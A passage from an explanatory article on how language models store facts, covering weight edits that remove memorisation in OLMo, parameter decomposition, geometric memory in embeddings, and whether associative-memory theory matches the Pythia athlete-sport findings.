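| TriviaQA with an article | Finding facts in a text | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
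| BoolQ | Finding facts in a text | 86.3% | 85.4% | 99% |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| MMLU-Pro Math | Mathematics | 23.4% | 15.8% | 68% |
| Boolean expressions | Logic | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |
| Formal fallacies | Logic | 54.0% | 52.0% | 96% |

On TriviaQA, the model lost 13.2 points when it had to recall the answer and 4 points when it had the relevant article. General damage does not seem to explain the larger loss. BalancedSubnet, a method trained to remove specific memorised passages, raised perplexity slightly more, to 23.6, but the model still scored 76.6 percent on TriviaQA without the article.

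The edit harmed arithmetic even more than recall. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same solution as the original until the last step, where it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. Merullo and colleagues don't know whether the model had memorised such sums or needs rarely used directions for precise calculation. The same uncertainty applies to facts, since a direction can have low average curvature because it performs a precise computation for a few inputs, without storing a fact.

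Rare facts seemed to depend most on the removed parts. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78 percent relative to the original model, while accuracy on naming a country's largest city hardly changed. Some of this follows from the method, because averaging over text gives a low curvature to any direction that the text rarely uses. The relations were also ranked only roughly by frequency. The ranking was based on how often another OLMo model represented each relation in a form that a linear map can read, and linear maps work poorly for the relation between a company and its chief executive, according to *Factual Association* (Kowshik and Feucht, 2024).

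The edited layers are about three-quarters of the way through a 32-layer model. In Pythia 2.8B, which also has 32 layers, the lookup of an athlete's sport is mostly complete by layer 6. If OLMo works similarly, the edit may have damaged the later steps that turn a stored fact into an answer and left much of the storage intact.

None of these experiments links a single part to a single fact, and the method makes such a link unlikely. The input directions v_j are all perpendicular, so there can't be more of them than the input has dimensions. An associative memory that holds more facts than the input has dimensions has overlapping keys, and most of these keys must be spread over many of the directions v_j. The ranking can separate widely shared weights from rarely used ones, but it would split individual facts among several parts. The singular value decomposition, which uses only the matrix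 itself, also finds memorised text. When Merullo and colleagues used it to choose which parts to remove, OLMo recited 3.0 percent of the training passages and 17.5 percent of the quotations, at about the same perplexity.

### Parts that a model can do without

*Parameter decomposition* drops the requirement that directions be perpendicular. It writes a matrix as

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_c^T,

with possibly more parts than W has rows or columns, and trains the vectors u_c and v_c. In the version by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a second network estimates for each token how necessary each part is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training makes as few parts as possible necessary. At the same time, it weakens the unnecessary parts in many combinations, including combinations chosen to do the most damage, and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same.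 A remainder term makes up any difference between W and the sum.

In principle, this could recover the facts in a linear memory. When the memory receives Michael Jordan's key, only his outer product is necessary, and those for all other athletes can be removed without harm because they add only cross-talk. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the method, says it should make it possible to study memorisation and its relation to storage capacity.

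Facts that share an answer complicate this. If Jordan and Tim Duncan both have the value u for basketball, their outer products add up to u (e_Jordan + e_Duncan)^T, which is also rank-one. A linear memory for 1,500 athletes and three sports could therefore be split into just three rank-one parts, one per sport. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the same problem in a toy network, where 64 separate circuits could merge into eight parts. They discourage merging by penalizing parts that are necessary for many tokens, but still find parts that seem to do two unrelated things.

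### Tiger Woods and Kobe Bryant

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) seems to report the only direct test on named facts so far. It decomposed GPT-2 small using just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The model needed 96 parts for both sentences together. In the MLP of layer 0, one part was active only at "Woods", and two were active only at "obe" (the end of "Kobe") and "Bryant".

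Christensen and Smith then suppressed these directions in the original model. Without the "Woods" direction, golf became much less likely, while the other sentence was largely unaffected. Basketball became least likely when they suppressed a direction at both of Bryant's names. They suggest they may have found where the model stores the two facts. They also note that the edited model still named Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

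A simpler explanation is that suppressing the "Woods" direction could make the token harder to recognise, which would damage every fact about Woods along with golf. A part that is active for one of two sentences only has to distinguish those two sentences, so it need not store the fact itself. The wider damage could occur if GPT-2's layer-0 MLP resembles Pythia's, which acts almost like a second embedding table for single tokens. The question about the most famous golfer cannot rule this out because it does not contain "Woods". Asking where Tiger Woods was born, or asking about other people called Woods, would be a better test. Christensen and Smith also checked the edit on 100 synthetic facts, which can reveal general damage but cannot show whether the edit affected one fact about Woods or all of them.

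### Larger decompositions

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 rank-one parts, of which about 10,000 were in use at the end of training. The model needed an average of 205 parts per token. With only the necessary parts switched on, its loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had about the same loss after 8 to 12 percent of its training. A long enough search still found combinations of the supposedly unnecessary parts that broke the model.

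Many parts responded to recognisable kinds of text. The detailed examples are about grammar and punctuation, such as gendered pronouns and closing brackets. The researchers called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about in the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, reached a less favourable conclusion when they applied the method of Bushnaq and colleagues to single matrices of larger models. They gave a language model, acting as judge, four texts that activated one part and one text that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The judge was right 37 percent of the time for parts from GPT-2 small, but only 20 percent for Gemma-2-2B and 22 percent for Qwen-3-8B.

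Their own method scored 68, 62 and 57 percent. It trains the weight decomposition together with a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream, and each of the autoencoder's features switches one part on or off. The parts also have to reproduce the matrix's own output, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues judge them by the model's final output. In Qwen, removing the parts most closely tied to a chosen feature affected that feature 6.7 times as selectively as removing random parts.

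Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts. One part in the first matrix of the layer-7 MLP responds to NBC, ABC, Fox and similar names. It feeds a part in the second matrix that is active in news-related text more generally. This link from organisations to their field is easy to interpret, but the first part responds to a whole group of organisations, like the baseball neuron in Pythia. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that some parts are coarser than the mechanisms they were looking for. For example, they had hoped to find a signal for the token after "John", but found a part that responds to any token that follows a name.

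A rough count suggests that most parts in such decompositions cannot be single facts. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has about 28 million parameters outside its embeddings. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, these could hold about 4 million facts with 10,000 possible answers each. If facts took up only 1 percent of that capacity, the model would still hold about 42,000, four times the number of parts in use. Some facts may be in the remainder, since a fact that rarely comes up adds almost nothing to the average loss. Others may correspond to combinations of parts. Since 205 of the 10,000 parts are necessary for a typical token, there are more than enough combinations for every fact to have its own. Each part would then serve many facts, as each neuron does in distributed storage.

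## Facts stored in the arrangement of embeddings

The theorems so far place the facts in weight matrices and treat the embeddings as fixed, usually as random vectors. But training also changes a language model's embeddings, so the model could store facts in how they are arranged. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) argue that this often happens. In their experiments, the embeddings of related entities ended up close together even if the entities had never appeared together in training.

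### A lookup table and an atlas

Noroozizadeh and colleagues compare one kind of memory to a lookup table of neighbouring countries and the other to an atlas. Suppose a model learns four borders: Portugal–Spain, Spain–France, France–Germany and Germany–Poland. These facts form a graph with five nodes and four edges. Every country can be a question or an answer, so each has a single embedding Φ that serves as both key and value.

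In an *associative* memory, the score for countries a and b is

Φ(a)^T W Φ(b),

where W is the sum of the outer products Φ(a) Φ(b)^T over all borders, in both directions. The embeddings can be arbitrary as long as they are nearly perpendicular. In five dimensions they can be exactly perpendicular, and then neighbours score 1 and all other pairs score 0.

A *geometric* memory has no matrix in between. The score is

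Φ(a)·Φ(b),

so the embeddings have to place neighbours close together. Two dimensions are enough for this example. If we put the countries on a circle at 0, 30, 60, 90 and 120 degrees, in order from Portugal to Poland, the scores are:

| Pair | Borders to cross | Associative score | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal, Spain | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Portugal, France | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Portugal, Germany | 3 | 0 | 0 |
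| Portugal, Poland | 4 | 0 | −0.50 |

Both memories rank Spain first among Portugal's possible neighbours. (In the geometric memory, Portugal's score with itself is higher, but trained networks usually learn to suppress it.) Only the geometric memory places Portugal closer to France than to Poland, although no fact pairs Portugal with either country. The associative memory contains this information indirectly. Multiplying by W twice leads from Portugal to France, and four times to Poland, but the model has to carry out every step.

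Arranging the embeddings on a circle makes exact recall harder. Spain scores 0.37 higher than France as Portugal's neighbour. With 100 countries along the same arc, the margin would be less than 0.001, and a small error in the vector could produce the wrong neighbour. More dimensions would help, but embeddings that encode distance have to overlap, and the penalties for crowded embeddings measure this overlap. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also suspect that such memories are harder to edit. Moving Portugal to correct one border would change its distance to every other country.

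### Finding paths the model has never seen

To test which kind of memory a trained network uses, they needed a task that is easy with one and very hard with the other. They chose a task on a *path-star graph*, in which thousands of separate paths (up to 10,000) lead away from a single root.

The model learns from two kinds of examples. In edge examples, it receives one node and must predict an adjacent one. These examples cover every edge in both directions. In path examples, it receives only the last node of a path, called the leaf, and must predict the whole path from the root to that leaf. These cover three-quarters of the paths, and the test uses the leaves of the remaining quarter.

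Suppose a test path is root → A → B → C → D → E. The model has learned each edge, but no path example has included A, B, C, D or E. Given E, it must write the root and then A. The nodes after A are easy, because each follows from a stored edge. But the root has 10,000 neighbours, and only the leaf, E, determines which one is right.

With an associative memory, the model would have to look up the node before E, then the nodes before D, C and B, before it writes A. Such a chain should be very hard to learn, since the training loss depends only on the final result. Getting three of the four lookups right lowers the loss no more than getting none right, so the loss provides no gradient toward a partial solution. The number of possible chains also grows exponentially with their length. However, nobody has proved that this particular task is hard. Most existing proofs show only that a class of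 such problems contains some hard ones.

Transformers nevertheless learned the task. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, they reached as much as 100 percent accuracy on unseen paths, while guessing the first node would succeed 0.01 percent of the time. Most of these models had 12 layers and an embedding dimension of 384. They learned to predict the first node even when it was the only node their path training covered, so they did not need hints from the rest of the path. Mamba models also succeeded, so the result does not depend on attention.

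The same transformer failed when Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze its embeddings at random values, even after 50,000 passes over the data. Transformers also failed when the graph was in the prompt instead of the weights, doing no better than chance even on graphs with only two to 20 paths.

The trained embeddings suggest how the successful models avoided the chain of lookups. In both transformers and Mamba, the embeddings of a path's first node (A) and leaf (E) were closer to each other than to those of nodes on other paths. If all nodes of a path lie near a common vector, the model can find A with one comparison by picking the neighbour of the root that best matches E.

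The result depends on the details of the task. Transformers trained on edges in only one direction failed to find paths from the root. When the paths branched, accuracy was much lower if the test branches shared no nodes with the training paths, though still above chance. In *Geometric Memory*, Poveda (2026) reached only about 60 percent accuracy in a small, unfinished reproduction with ten paths.

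### Why not a lookup table?

An associative memory would fit the training edges just as well, so it is unclear why the models developed a geometry. Practice in finding paths may contribute, but the geometry also appeared without it, when Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained models on edges alone. When they then fine-tuned such a model to find paths, it briefly reached high accuracy on unseen paths before its performance collapsed.

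The models also had enough parameters to store the graph as a lookup table. Storing 50,000 edges in both directions takes about 1.6 million bits, which would require about 800,000 parameters at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. The MLPs of a 12-layer transformer with d = 384 and m = 4d have about 14 million parameters. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested this directly on tiny graphs, such as a ring of 15 nodes. Networks with frozen embeddings stored every edge associatively, but the same networks developed a geometry when their embeddings were trainable. This happened even without weight decay or dropout, two common methods that discourage memorising.

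A lookup table is also no harder to learn, since a single gradient step can produce the plain sum of outer products. In a wide network with frozen embeddings, two steps were enough to store all the edges of a tiny graph, whereas a geometric arrangement of the embeddings took 100 to 200 steps to form.

Perhaps the geometry is a shorter description of the same facts. To compare the two, let E be the number of edges and n the number of nodes. An associative memory has to name the node at the other end of each edge, which takes about

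E log n bits.

A geometric memory has to record a position for every node. With Δ distinguishable positions along each of d dimensions, this takes

n d log Δ bits.

A graph with 10,000 paths of six nodes, counting the root, has about 50,000 nodes and the same number of edges. The lookup table therefore needs about 780,000 bits, or twice that if it stores both directions of each edge separately. Noroozizadeh and colleagues estimate that the geometry's number of dimensions can be as low as the logarithm of the number of paths, which is about 13 here. With six positions along each dimension, the embeddings of all the nodes take about 1.7 million bits, so the geometry is no smaller than the table. The two memories also need weights with a similar sum of squares.

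This comparison applies to graphs with about as many edges as nodes. If every node had hundreds of neighbours, a lookup table would need many more bits, while the number of embeddings would stay the same. Storing the graph geometrically could then take far fewer bits than the table if the graph had a suitable structure.

These tests rule out only simple explanations. Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave open whether a subtler property, such as how flat the loss is around a solution, favours the geometry. Training settings also affect the outcome. On the ring of 15 nodes, large initial embeddings and a low learning rate produced a purely associative memory, while raising the learning rate or adding strong weight decay restored the geometry.

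### The spectral-bias account

Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the shape of the geometry to the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph. Let A now be the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 everywhere else, and let D be a diagonal matrix with each node's number of neighbours. The top eigenvector of A − D gives every node the same number, so it contains no information about the graph. For the five countries, the next one assigns these numbers:

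| Portugal | Spain | France | Germany | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.59 | 0 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

This eigenvector orders the countries from west to east, although each fact involved only two neighbours. The top eigenvectors change gradually from one node to the next, so they capture the overall layout of the graph. Lower eigenvectors change more abruptly between neighbours.

To see why training might favour the top eigenvectors, Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied a model that consists only of an embedding table V, with one row per node. It scores pairs by their dot product and trains on single edges with the cross-entropy loss. Each step of gradient descent changes V by

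ΔV = η C V, where C = (D^(−1)A − P) + (D^(−1)A − P)^T.

Here η is the learning rate, and P contains the probabilities the model currently assigns to each pair. If the initial embeddings are long and nearly perpendicular, every node predicts itself, so P is close to the identity matrix. C is then roughly a rescaled A − D, whose eigenvalues are zero or negative. Directions with negative eigenvalues shrink, and those with the most negative eigenvalues shrink fastest.

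As the embeddings start to overlap, the probabilities spread to other nodes, and the eigenvalues of C rise towards zero. The top eigenvalues reach zero first, so the corresponding parts of V stop shrinking while the rest keep shrinking. In a model with 100 dimensions, the nodes of a ring ended up on a circle in only two of those dimensions.

This preference for the top eigenvectors is called *spectral bias*. Earlier analyses attributed it to a shortage of dimensions, explicit regularisation or training on distant nodes, but none of these applies here. The argument is only partly a proof because it assumes that the eigenvectors stay the same during training, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed but could not derive.

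The simple model also has no matrix W between its embeddings, so it cannot form an ordinary associative memory. It can account for what a geometry looks like, but not for why a transformer learns one instead of a lookup table. Transformers' embeddings were less orderly than the simple model's, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that transformers mix geometric and associative memory.

Embeddings trained on natural language show a similar connection. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives the arrangement of word embeddings from the eigenvectors of a matrix of co-occurrence statistics.

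### Subjects that carry their own answers

The path-star graph has only one kind of relation, while ordinary facts involve many. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* extends the idea to S subjects and R relations. In its main construction, each subject's embedding has R blocks, one for each relation, and each block holds a code for the answer. Michael Jordan's embedding would have one block for his sport and another for his birthplace. The MLP uses the relation to select a block and ReLU to suppress the others.

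With d = 6R log S + 1 and a hidden width of order R log S, this design returns all SR facts. The MLP stores none of them, so it can be very small. The model as a whole does not save parameters, because the facts are stored in the embedding table. The parameter counts in the earlier theorems did not include this table's S·d entries.

Gradient descent finds similar solutions. In one-layer transformers trained on 4,096 subjects with random answers, 128 dimensions were enough for 16 relations when the embeddings were trainable, while frozen embeddings required 512. The facts contain about 700,000 bits, so an MLP with d = 128 and m = 4d would have to store more than 5 bits per parameter to hold them all, well above the rates measured in language models. The embedding table has four times as many parameters as this MLP.

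They also varied the number of subjects, S, from 128 to 32,768, with eight relations. The smallest sufficient d grew in proportion to log S when the embeddings were trainable. When they were frozen and m was 4d, it grew in proportion to about √S, as the theorems for random embeddings predict.

In a further test, the researchers froze a trained model, drew a new set of random facts and calculated subject embeddings that encoded them. The old MLP produced correct answers to many questions about the new facts without further training. Garcia and colleagues did the reverse, swapping the MLP.

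When models with too few dimensions made mistakes, they usually gave the correct answer to a different question about the same subject, such as a birthplace instead of an occupation. Such answers made up 78 to 84 percent of the errors with d between 24 and 48. In a comparison at equal accuracy, their share was 84 percent with trained embeddings and 39 percent with frozen ones. The kind of error could therefore help distinguish the two kinds of memory, but the researchers have not yet tried this on pretrained models.

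Chains of facts are harder to store this way. In the path-star graph, one vector can stand for a whole path because the paths never meet. But if every person has ten relations to other people, three-step questions about one person can have up to 1,000 different answers. The paper proves that a model that answers directly needs either a very large embedding or enough weights elsewhere to store many of the facts. Writing out the intermediate answers avoids this requirement. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) likewise describes chains of stored facts as hard for ordinary transformers to learn.

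### Traces in pretrained models

All of these experiments used small models and artificial facts. Noroozizadeh and colleagues do not expect extending the results to natural language to be simple, because names have several tokens and text presents relationships in less regular ways. They also think the associative view is sufficient for facts unconnected to each other.

In pretrained models, most token embeddings are close to perpendicular. *LLaCO* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between token embeddings in eight models and found that it was at most 0.1 in magnitude for 94.8 to 99.9 percent of pairs. Among random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, the embedding size of Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than one pair in a billion would exceed that level. At the measured percentages, each token in a vocabulary of 100,000 would still exceed it with about 90 to 5,200 others on average, so related tokens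 could form clusters.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* provides the most direct evidence about natural facts, using linear probes. The probes tried to predict the output vector of the answer from the vector at the last token of the subject's name. In three Llama and Qwen models, they ranked the right answer first for 53 to 55 percent of the facts that the models could recall, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always choosing the most common answer. The probes worked best about three-quarters of the way through the models and less well on the input embeddings.

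These results agree with what the Google DeepMind team found for sports in Pythia, but the probes do not show whether the models use the attributes or how the attributes come to be encoded. A name that spans several tokens has no single row in the embedding table, so some later layer has to add the attributes. That layer could still rely on a sum of outer products.

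## Whether the theory and the Pythia findings conflict

The theory and the Pythia findings can conflict only if we take one of the theoretical constructions as a description of Pythia and check it against the observations. Nichani and colleagues prove that some set of weights can store a large number of facts, while the team at Google DeepMind failed to explain the weights that training produced in one Pythia model. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), who know how the facts are stored because they put them there, call their approach in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* "constructive, rather than mechanistic" interpretability.

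| | Memory of Nichani and colleagues | Lookup of sports in Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Subject vector plus relation vector | First-name vector plus surname vector |
| Depth | One hidden layer | Five MLP layers that build on each other |
| Embeddings | Random and fixed | Learned with the rest of the model |
| Answers | Distinct, or shared by a limited number of facts | Three sports |
| Size | Many more facts than neurons | 1,500 known facts, about 50,000 neurons |

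### What the two sides share

In both the theory and Pythia, the MLP receives a sum of two token vectors. In Theorem 4, the subject and the relation occupy separate halves of the embedding space. Google DeepMind found that Pythia's first two layers similarly place the vector for each token of a name in a different subspace.

The theory and Pythia differ in what is added together, though. In the theory, a relation is added to a subject, and the MLP returns the one answer that fits both. In Pythia, the two halves of a subject's name are added, and early MLPs look up the sport whether or not the prompt is about sports. The relation matters only later, when attention heads read out the answer. The theory's assumptions don't hold for Pythia even if we treat the first name as the subject and the surname as the relation, because Nichani and colleagues assume that no two relations share an answer,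 and both "Jordan" and "Duncan" can lead to basketball.

The theory and the Pythia findings also agree on distributed storage. A neuron in Pythia has 2d = 5,120 weights. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, these weights could hold about 770 facts with 10,000 possible answers each, so a neuron that stored only one fact would waste nearly all of its capacity. But one neuron can't return 770 different answers by itself, because it can only add multiples of one output vector. In a memory near its capacity, each neuron must therefore help store many facts, and most facts must depend on many neurons.

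The Google DeepMind team saw roughly this, but it is weak evidence for any particular construction, because every efficient memory would look this way. Nobody has measured how close Pythia's early layers are to their capacity.

### Why the weights do not list the facts

Suppose we know that a matrix A is a sum of outer products, but we have neither the keys nor the values. The earlier memory with d = 2 stored that Michael Jordan plays basketball and Babe Ruth plays baseball, and A had the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The same matrix is also

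A = (0.8, 0.6)(0.6, 0.8)^T + (−0.6, 0.8)(0.8, −0.6)^T.

This is a memory of two different facts, whose keys are also perpendicular and of length 1. A gives no reason to prefer one reading over the other.

The same holds for any number of facts. Let the N keys be the columns of a matrix E and the corresponding values the columns of a matrix U, so that A = U E^T. For any N × N rotation Q, the product Q Q^T is the identity matrix, and therefore

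A = (UQ)(EQ)^T.

This is another sum of N outer products, in which each new key is a mixture of the old keys and each new value is a mixture of the old values.

With at most d facts, the ambiguity disappears if the keys are perpendicular to each other, the values are too, and every fact has a different strength. The singular value decomposition then recovers the facts exactly. With more than d facts, the keys can't all be perpendicular. A also has rank at most d, so it can always be written as a sum of d outer products. For example, a memory with d = 1,000 that stores 10,000 facts is also an exact sum of 1,000 outer products, so the number of facts can't be determined from A.

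Knowing the values would not help either. More than d values are linearly dependent, so we can change the keys without changing the sum. Knowing the keys does help, since we can use them to read out the answers.

The Google DeepMind team had the keys: they could compute the vector for any athlete's name and pass it through the five MLPs to get a sport. But that amounts to running the model, and they wanted to know how the weights produce the answer. The ambiguity matters for that question. Neurons in an MLP are well-defined units, unlike the directions in a single matrix, but if each neuron's output vector blends contributions from many facts, the vector alone does not determine what those contributions were.

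### A claim that is true of every MLP

Showing that Pythia's MLPs are associative memories would not settle whether the theory and the Pythia findings conflict. Under the rewriting theorem of Garcia and colleagues, any MLP with one hidden layer equals a kernel memory that stores the MLP's own outputs for a sample of inputs, as long as the sample produces enough independent activation patterns. The theorem applies equally to an MLP that has memorised facts about athletes, one that adds numbers, and almost any untrained MLP with random weights. An experiment on Pythia therefore can't support the claim that its MLPs are associative memories, because no result could refute it.

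The sample could just as well consist of cities or chess openings. The 1,500 athletes alone would be too few, because they can produce at most 1,500 independent activation vectors and each of Pythia's MLPs has about 10,000 neurons. We would have to add at least 8,500 other inputs before the theorem applied.

Google DeepMind describes a similar rewriting for single neurons. On a finite list of inputs, a neuron can be written exactly as a lookup table of its activations. A neuron that outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge becomes "3 × LeBron James + 1 × Aaron Judge", plus a term for each other input on the list. The output of a layer is a sum of such tables. The team notes that this also works for networks that generalise, such as an image classifier restricted to a fixed set of pictures. For a neuron that detects vertical edges, the table is correct, but "vertical edge" is a much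 better description.

To be testable by experiment, a claim has to be about the kernel or the neurons. One such claim would be that two athletes with the same surname barely activate each other's facts. Another would be that a neuron's input weights are unrelated to the answers.

### The baseball neuron and the random first layer

The basic construction of Nichani and colleagues does imply a claim of this kind. Its input weights are random, so any difference in a neuron's response to different sports should be due to chance. If we pick a baseball player and another athlete at random, a neuron would be more active for the baseball player about half the time. With 500 baseball players and 1,000 other athletes, this figure would vary by about 1.6 percentage points from neuron to neuron. The highest among 50,000 neurons would be around 57 percent, whereas Pythia's baseball neuron reaches 89 percent.

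Ablating the baseball neuron also made "baseball" noticeably less likely. If 50,000 neurons contributed equally to the answer, removing one would hardly change it.

The calculation assumes random keys. Real names contain some hints about the sport, which could raise the figure for a random neuron a little, but it is hard to see how they could raise it to 89 percent. Pythia therefore does not fit the construction with a random first layer, at least not everywhere. This does not rule out constructions whose input weights depend on the facts. The full proof of Theorem 2 stores the facts in those weights, and the most efficient version by Garcia and colleagues also adapts the weights to the facts.

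A more serious mismatch is that the capacity theorems describe a one-layer memory, while the Pythia findings concern a stack of five MLPs. The stack can contain a one-layer memory if the other four layers do nothing, so the theorems still give a minimum for what it could store. They do not predict how training distributes storage across the layers. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) assumes that additional layers only add neurons for recall, without interacting significantly. In Pythia, cutting the connections between the layers damaged recall, and most of the non-linear signal came from neurons whose inputs had already combined the two names. These results are evidence against the layers acting as five independent memories.

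### Three sports and random keys

Theorem 1 requires each question to have a different answer, but the Pythia questions about athletes share three answers. To see how much this matters, suppose that Pythia's keys were random unit vectors with d = 2,560 and that 500 athletes played each sport.

A plain sum of outer products gives the right sport a signal of 1. The 500 facts that share each answer produce cross-talk of about

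√(500/2,560) ≈ 0.44

in the score of every sport. The difference between the right sport's score and one rival's then averages 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.62, so that rival wins about 5.5 percent of the time. With two rivals, the memory misreads nearly one athlete in ten, or roughly 140 of the 1,500.

A fitted linear map would make no mistakes. In d = 2,560 dimensions, 1,500 random keys are almost certainly linearly independent, so we can choose any output for each key and solve for a matrix that returns them all exactly. Only three scores matter, and they depend on 3d = 7,680 numbers.

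The same method would work if we assigned the sports at random, so a linear probe that fits all 1,500 athletes would prove nothing about what the model has stored. This is why the Google DeepMind team tested their probes on held-out athletes. With random keys, a probe would do no better than guessing on those athletes. In Pythia, probes already beat guessing on the sum of the two name vectors and improved from layer to layer. The learned vectors therefore contain information that random keys lack, and the MLPs move players of the same sport towards a common direction.

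If athletes had random keys, recalling their sports would not require an MLP. The difficulty comes from how names are put together.

### What changes when names are sums

When each name is the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector, any linear map's scores for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan add up to the same total as its scores for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. A linear map therefore cannot recognise both players and reject both invented names. This limitation was the original reason for the hashing hypothesis.

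The conflict can be worse for real athletes. If there were also a Michael Duncan and a Tim Jordan who both played baseball, the basketball score minus the baseball score would have to be positive for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan and negative for the other two. But this difference must add up to the same total for each pair, so no linear map could classify all four correctly, however large d is.

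This happens because adding a first-name vector to a surname vector produces name vectors that occupy very few dimensions. With 100 first names and 100 surnames, there are 10,000 possible names, but their vectors span at most 199 dimensions, whereas random keys for 10,000 names would span all 2,560.

The list of athletes may be easier to fit than this suggests. A linear map can fit every athlete on a list if the name vectors are linearly independent and no chain of shared names forms a loop like the one in the four names above. Google DeepMind does not report how many such loops its data contain. But the model also has to handle people who are not on the list, and it shouldn't assume that everyone named Michael Duncan plays basketball.

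The constructed memories deal with sums in different ways, depending on their kernels. Suppose a memory stores only that Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan play basketball, and that the vectors for all first names and surnames are perpendicular and equally long. The basketball scores are then:

| Kernel | Michael Jordan | Michael Duncan |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product (linear memory) | 1 | 1 |
| Squared dot product (Garcia and colleagues) | 1 | 0.5 |
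| Product of the overlaps of the two parts (Theorem 4) | 1 | 0 |

The invented name "Michael Duncan" shares half of its vector with each of the two real players. A linear memory adds the two overlaps of 0.5 and gives the name a score of 1, the same as Michael Jordan's. Squaring reduces each overlap to 0.25 and the score to 0.5, and in Theorem 4 a half-match contributes nothing to the score.

In principle, one hidden layer could do what Pythia does with five. A layer as wide as one of Pythia's could probably do it even with random input weights. With 10,000 random neurons, the activations for 1,500 different names would normally be linearly independent, so we could fit the output weights to produce whatever sport we assign to each name.

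A readable solution would also fit. Huang and colleagues use neurons that each respond to one subject paired with any relation that leads to a particular answer. Applied to names, one neuron could respond to "Michael" paired with the surname of any Michael who plays basketball. If the token vectors were perpendicular, 500 first names and three sports would take at most 1,500 such neurons. Pythia's 1,500 correct answers would be the same whether it used this solution, the random layer or one of many others. But the five layers have to store far more than these sports, and a solution small enough for one list may be too large for everything Pythia has to store.

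### The argument from pure memorisation

Google DeepMind has a more general explanation for why the lookup was hard to interpret. A task is *pure memorisation* if known examples do not help to guess new ones, beyond showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers does little to help guess which team Donovan Mitchell plays for.

The argument distinguishes two kinds of feature. A *microfeature*, such as "is Michael Jordan", describes a single example or a small group of closely related ones. A *macrofeature*, such as "first name is George", applies to many examples. In a pure memorisation task, no macrofeature available before the lookup can help to find the answer, because it would then also help with new examples. ("Plays basketball" is a macrofeature too, but the network has it only once the lookup has succeeded.)

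The activations between input and answer can therefore represent only irrelevant macrofeatures or combinations of microfeatures. First names, for instance, remain readable through Pythia's five layers because the residual stream carries them along, but this does not explain how the model finds the sport. A combination of microfeatures might be a weighted list of athletes, with no simpler description than the list itself. In that case, we cannot break the lookup down into meaningful steps, and the only complete explanation is the table of inputs and answers.

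The part about macrofeatures is true by definition, but the step from "no useful macrofeatures" to "nothing to interpret" is weaker. "Is Michael Jordan" is a clear feature, and a network with one neuron per athlete would be easy to interpret even though it performed pure memorisation. Such a network is unlikely because each fact would take up thousands of weights. The argument therefore depends on the capacity results to explain why a network would blend its microfeatures instead of keeping them separate.

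Those results also show that a memory can have a short explanation even if it has no meaningful intermediate features. In the basic MLP of Nichani and colleagues, no individual neuron has a meaning, but one formula gives every output vector from the list of facts. The Google DeepMind team allows for such explanations, and suggests that a memorising network might resemble *bagging*, a method that adds up many weak classifiers whose errors are unrelated.

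The constructed MLP is close to that description. With 100,000 facts, d = 1,000 and m = 10,000, each neuron adds on average one ten-thousandth of the signal to the right answer's score, along with noise about ten times as large, so any single neuron is nearly useless. Over all 10,000 neurons, the signals add up to 1, while the noise mostly cancels, leaving about 0.1.

The team objects to looking for such structures for practical reasons. They know of no efficient way to search for them, and rejecting one hypothesis leaves many similar ones open. They also doubt that an explanation like bagging would be much use without meaningful intermediate steps. They suggest asking why a model gives an answer instead of how, for example by tracing the answer to the training texts that influenced it.

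### Rules of thumb

The argument has an exception for what the team calls *memorisation with rules of thumb*. For example, one can form the plural of most English nouns by adding "s", and only exceptions such as "children" require pure lookup. A model that does this may well have useful macrofeatures, so it makes sense to look for them.

Correlated facts are another case. If most blue points in a dataset are circles and most red points are crosses, a network can store colour and shape together in less capacity than it would need to store them separately, even if neither follows from a point's position. An athlete's team and sport are also correlated, since anyone who plays for the Chicago Bulls plays basketball.

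The sports task falls partly under this exception. Some surnames suggest a sport, and a name's cultural origin may too. These clues cannot explain most of what Pythia recalls, but a neuron that responds to them could look meaningful even if the rest of the lookup has no meaningful parts.

*Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* removes the hints altogether. Its network receives the sum of two token vectors and has to return a random bit for every possible pair. If each token can take 100 values, the table has 10,000 bits. Networks with random embeddings could learn the whole table at about 2 bits per parameter, which happens to match Allen-Zhu and Li's figure for language models. The solution was spread over all the neurons.

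We can think of each neuron in this network as adding one block to the table. Take a table for three first tokens (rows) and three second tokens (columns):

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
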